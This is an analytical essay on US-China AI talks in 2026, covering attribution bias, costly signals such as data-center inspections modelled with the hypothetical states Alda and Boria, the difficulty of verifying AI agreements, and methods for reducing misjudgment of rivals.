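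In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Both governments had a practical reason to talk. The newest American models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that month, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same.

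Yet people on each side attributed the other's interest in talking to weakness. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), analysts interpreted Xi's proposed framework of "strategic stability" as an attempt to buy time. On the Chinese side, Asia Times (July 2026) cited a Global Times commentary that attributed American behavior to panic about Chinese models, and the columnist Chen Xia, who called Trump's overture a maneuver before the November midterm elections. These views conflict, since the skeptics in each country assume that the other country is losing.

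Chen also predicted that the talks would produce only toothless clauses on risk, with no relief from export controls, and that Washington would contain China more openly after the election. Much of this came true. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington kept chip controls out of its main proposal. Washington also restricted remote access to chips 13 days after the election. It would be unfair to dismiss such an accurate forecast as prejudice, though Chen could still be wrong about the motive, since officials may have been drafting the remote-access rule for months.

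On September 20, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). By September 26, the two countries had agreed to a communication channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*). Chinese officials knew the channel was an American idea and still accepted it within a week, which counts against any strong form of reactive devaluation.

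However, there was little in it to object to. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian listed the open questions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, including what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what follows if it doesn't. On November 24 Abiri asked in the Chinese news outlet Caixin what the two sides should discuss next, and the outlet still listed the November round as upcoming. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the round took place.

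Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterward that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention military decisions. Bessent may have exaggerated, or Chinese officials may have left that part out. An American who distrusts China could think the omission lets Beijing avoid the commitment later, while a Chinese official who distrusts the United States could think Bessent claimed an agreement Xi never made.

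Leaders also have to defend talks at home, and the arguments that persuade their own hawks can alarm the other side. In July, former American officials said AI safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a good argument for an American audience, but a Chinese official who read it might conclude that the talks were a way to spy.

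### Why giving something up can persuade

In the 1980s researchers asked Americans about a plan to cut nuclear weapons. Ninety percent called it even-handed or favorable to the United States when they thought Ronald Reagan had proposed it, but only 44 percent did when they thought the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had.

In December 1988 Gorbachev announced a step that was harder to discount. He would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Some American officials were still suspicious, including Brent Scowcroft, the incoming national security adviser, who thought Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. But removing the tanks would make an invasion of Western Europe harder whatever Gorbachev privately wanted. Andrew Kydd, who built the model of the spiral, later argued that sacrifices like this helped end the Cold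 War because a Soviet leader bent on expansion would not have made them. Soviet economic weakness probably mattered too, since it gave Gorbachev a reason to cut his army whether or not doing so reassured the West.

A gesture separates the two kinds of state if it costs a security seeker less than the trust it earns, but costs a greedy state more:

$$c_S < b_S \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_G > b_G$$

Here *c* is the cost of the gesture, *b* is the benefit of being trusted, and the subscripts stand for security-seeking and greedy states. Suppose Boria is considering whether to let Aldan inspectors into its data center:

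| | Security-seeking Boria | Greedy Boria |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of exposing secrets | 6 | 6 |
| Cost of losing a place to prepare an attack | 0 | 15 |
| Total cost | 6 | 21 |
| Benefit of being trusted | 10 | 14 |
| Does it let inspectors in? | Yes | No |

Promises alone persuade so little because a greedy Boria gains more from being trusted than one that isn't greedy. It can more easily exploit a neighbor that has relaxed.

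Alda's cabinet can't know these figures exactly. Suppose it thinks there is a 34 percent chance that Boria is greedy. It also thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a peaceful Boria would let inspectors in, and a 10 percent chance that a greedy one would. If Boria lets them in, the cabinet should lower its estimate of the chance that Boria is greedy to about 7 percent.

Costly signals may also make the attribution error less likely. Ministers who distrust Boria can always attribute a friendly speech to cunning. To dismiss the inspections, they would have to explain how Boria could prepare an attack with Aldans in the building, and intelligence officers could investigate that explanation. Boria should probably not wait too long to send such signals, because groups seem less likely to change their judgment of an adversary once they have formed one.

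### Secrecy, imitation and software

The signal fails if a greedy Boria can fake it. If Boria can move its military work to a second data center that the inspectors never see, opening the first one loses it only 3 units of opportunity instead of 15. Its total loss is then 9, which is less than the 14 it gains. If Alda's cabinet thinks a greedy Boria would do this with probability 0.60, letting inspectors in should lower the cabinet's estimate of the chance that Boria is greedy only from 34 to 31 percent.

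The need to protect secrets can also keep a peaceful state from sending the signal. If inspectors might steal an AI model or learn how Boria defends its networks, the harm from exposing secrets could rise from 6 units to 12. A security-seeking Boria would then refuse inspections, and Alda would be wrong to treat the refusal as proof of greed. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official writing in the same collection as Xiao, warns that the openness needed to check an agreement on AI could create real security weaknesses or raise fears of espionage.

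Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem" with AI. Software with military uses may run on civilian networks as well as military ones, and outsiders can hardly tell which military drones or satellites use AI. Inspectors can count tanks and recount them a year later, but a government can copy a program in minutes or change it after the inspectors leave.

Hardware is easier to check. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips to test whether a country had described its large training runs truthfully. But they would learn little about what the country did with a model afterward, and they would miss any chips they didn't know about, such as smuggled ones.

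Promises of human control are especially easy to fake. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese contributors to the collection, argues that governments must be able to demonstrate human control as well as assert it, because in many systems the person does little more than give formal approval. An officer who has five seconds to approve a list of targets is still technically part of the decision. If Trump and Xi agreed to what Bessent described, neither can easily check whether the other is complying.

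Kahl suggests steps that would be easier to see. Each side could announce military exercises that involve AI, such as drone swarms, and share the safety lessons afterward. The other side could then watch for unannounced swarms. A government with hostile aims might still comply, since announcing an exercise reveals little, so the practice would do more to prevent false alarms than to prove good intentions.

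### Can people correct the error in themselves?

Better signals would help less if officials kept misreading them, and telling people about the attribution error may not be enough to correct it. Paula Pietromonaco and Richard Nisbett tested a similar approach in 1982 by having people read about an experiment in which theology students, on their way to another building, passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 10 percent of those running late. Whether they stopped had no clear connection with their religious motives. People who read about these results still expected helpfulness in similar situations to depend heavily on character, and their predictions differed little from those of people who had not read about the experiment.

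Warnings about bias may even do harm. Renshon told Harvard Magazine about two experiments with opposite results. In a negotiation exercise at Harvard Business School, people who had learned about overconfidence showed less of it and did much better than people who hadn't. In the other experiment, making people more aware of the attribution error "had the effect of making the bias more pronounced." The magazine doesn't name that experiment, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. One possible reason is that people spot a bias more easily in others than in themselves. An Aldan minister who learns about the attribution error may conclude that the Borians are the ones making it.

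Making people answer for their judgments has worked better. In 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock used a version of Jones and Harris's essay task. Readers who learned beforehand that they would have to justify their impressions of the writer made much more allowance for the writer having been assigned a side. Readers who learned this only after finishing the essay did not. Alda's prime minister could therefore tell ministers, before they open the file on Boria's data center, that they will have to defend their explanation of it. But Tetlock also found that people who know what their audience thinks tend to adopt its views, so a minister who has to answer to a hawkish parliament may prepare a hawkish explanation.

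Taking more time over a decision can help or hurt. Abbe recommends slowing decisions down because time pressure, fatigue and threat push people toward automatic judgments. But the players in Roderick Kramer's experiment grew more suspicious as they thought about one another's motives, although they had learned nothing new. By Bayes' rule, their estimates should hardly have changed. Extra time seems more likely to help if officials use it to gather new information.

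### Asking instead of imagining

Abbe calls this *perspective seeking*, which means looking for information about what a rival thinks and revising one's beliefs accordingly. Imagining the rival's view instead made Chinese respondents in the paired survey more inclined to escalate. The psychologists Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley compared the two approaches in 2018. Across 25 experiments, trying to imagine someone else's perspective did not consistently make people more accurate. Asking the other person did improve accuracy. Asking may be less useful between rivals, who have more reason to lie than the people in those experiments did.

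Landau-Wells helps explain why effort isn't enough. The Americans in her survey were good at guessing what worried other people only if they saw about as much danger themselves. Agreement about the danger mattered more than sharing a party or ideology. Half of those guessing thought about the other people's emotions first, but this didn't make their guesses about the threats significantly more accurate.

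If this carries over to foreign policy, the Americans best able to judge what China fears may be those who think American power is dangerous, and a security agency might hesitate to hire them. Abbe's own, less awkward advice is to recruit more people with bicultural backgrounds, who already have practice switching between points of view, and to test how strongly candidates want quick, definite answers.

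Abbe also recommends several techniques for checking an analysis. One is the *four ways of seeing*, a table of how each side views itself and the other. For the data centers it might look like this:

| | Alda's data center | Boria's data center |
|---|---|---|
| **As Aldans see it** | It protects us. | It is a bid for dominance. |
| **As Borians see it** | It is a bid for dominance. | It protects us. |

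The table makes it hard to overlook that Boria has a view of Alda. But if Aldan analysts fill in the bottom row from imagination, they are only doing perspective taking in a neater format. They would do better to cite a Borian document or conversation for each entry and leave the box empty if they have none. The US Army has taught the method for years, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes judgments of a rival more accurate.

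In a *premortem*, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott and colleagues, people who did this for a plan to handle a flu outbreak lost more confidence in it than people who used other methods, such as listing its pros and cons. This helps with overconfidence, but the attribution error is a different problem, so Alda's ministers would have to apply the premortem to their explanation of Boria's behavior. They would imagine learning five years later that Boria was only afraid, and ask what they had missed. They should also do the reverse, imagining that Boria was greedy all along.

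A *red team* is a group that argues the rival's side or attacks its own side's plans. Such role-playing has limits. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who sincerely disagreed with a group stimulated better thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate. The assigned advocates could leave the others more convinced of their original view. A red team might work better if it includes analysts who really think Boria is afraid.

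Language training is the slowest of Abbe's remedies, and few Americans speak a Chinese language. The psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues found in 2012 that people who made a choice in a foreign language were less influenced by whether the options were presented as gains or losses. Nobody seems to have shown that using a foreign language reduces the attribution error. The stronger reason for analysts to learn Chinese is to read what Chinese officials write for one another. Abbe notes that the United States has built up language skills during several wars and let them lapse afterward.

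### What have unofficial talks produced?

Unofficial dialogues put perspective seeking into practice. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought American and Chinese experts together to discuss AI and national security. Participants can ask questions that diplomats would avoid, and their governments can disown whatever they say.

They have mainly produced ideas. Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: what starts it, what the system does, what harm results and how the injured state responds. She admits that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely such a crisis is. Sun agrees that the probabilities can't be calculated yet and proposes keeping logs of AI failures. He also wants crisis channels to include technical checks that could distinguish a real malfunction from a deliberate attack. Alda would need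 such checks if ten Borian drones crossed into its waters together.

Scientists have held a separate series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

It is hard to tell how much of this reaches the people in charge. Yuyuan Tantian consulted a core participant in unofficial US-China talks for its post on the November agenda and reported that the prospects for cooperation looked better than a few months earlier. The experts who attend such talks are probably more trusting than their governments, so arguments that convince them might not convince either side's generals.

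### The hawk's reply

A hawk can point to a case in which restraint failed badly. In 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a treaty that banned them but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, partly behind a civilian organization that also did pharmaceutical work. An analyst who attributed Soviet secrecy to fear of Western spies would have avoided the attribution error but been wrong. The case resembles AI because civilian and military work can look alike in both fields, as when a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons.

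After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) argued that strategic competition had not changed and that future engagement would focus on testing commitments and limiting risks. Doves can accept most of that, but they disagree with hawks about what to risk to test the other side's commitments.

The hawk is also right to be wary of training that simply makes officials less suspicious. Suppose Alda's ministers think there is an 80 percent chance that one rival is greedy, which it is, and a 50 percent chance that another is, although it is really peaceful. If Alda treats a rival as hostile above 43 percent, as in the earlier example with a spiral, it guards against both. A course that halves every estimate would lower these to 40 and 25 percent, so Alda would trust both rivals and the greedy one would exploit it. A good course would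 teach the ministers to allow for the pressure each rival is under, which might lower the second estimate to 30 percent and leave the first near 80. Either kind of course could produce milder answers in the paired surveys on perspective taking, which asked people how they wanted to respond to a rival.

Alda can also limit what it would lose by being wrong. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a state take small conciliatory steps, announce them in advance, invite its rival to respond in kind, and keep enough force to retaliate if the rival takes advantage. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Nikita Khrushchev soon said the Soviet Union would stop building strategic bombers, and that summer the two governments agreed on a partial test ban. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the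 episode, thought the Soviets were probably about to phase out those bombers anyway. Still, Kennedy had risked little, because he could have resumed testing if the Soviets had. Alda could take a similarly small first step by opening one data center for a month and waiting to see what Boria opens.
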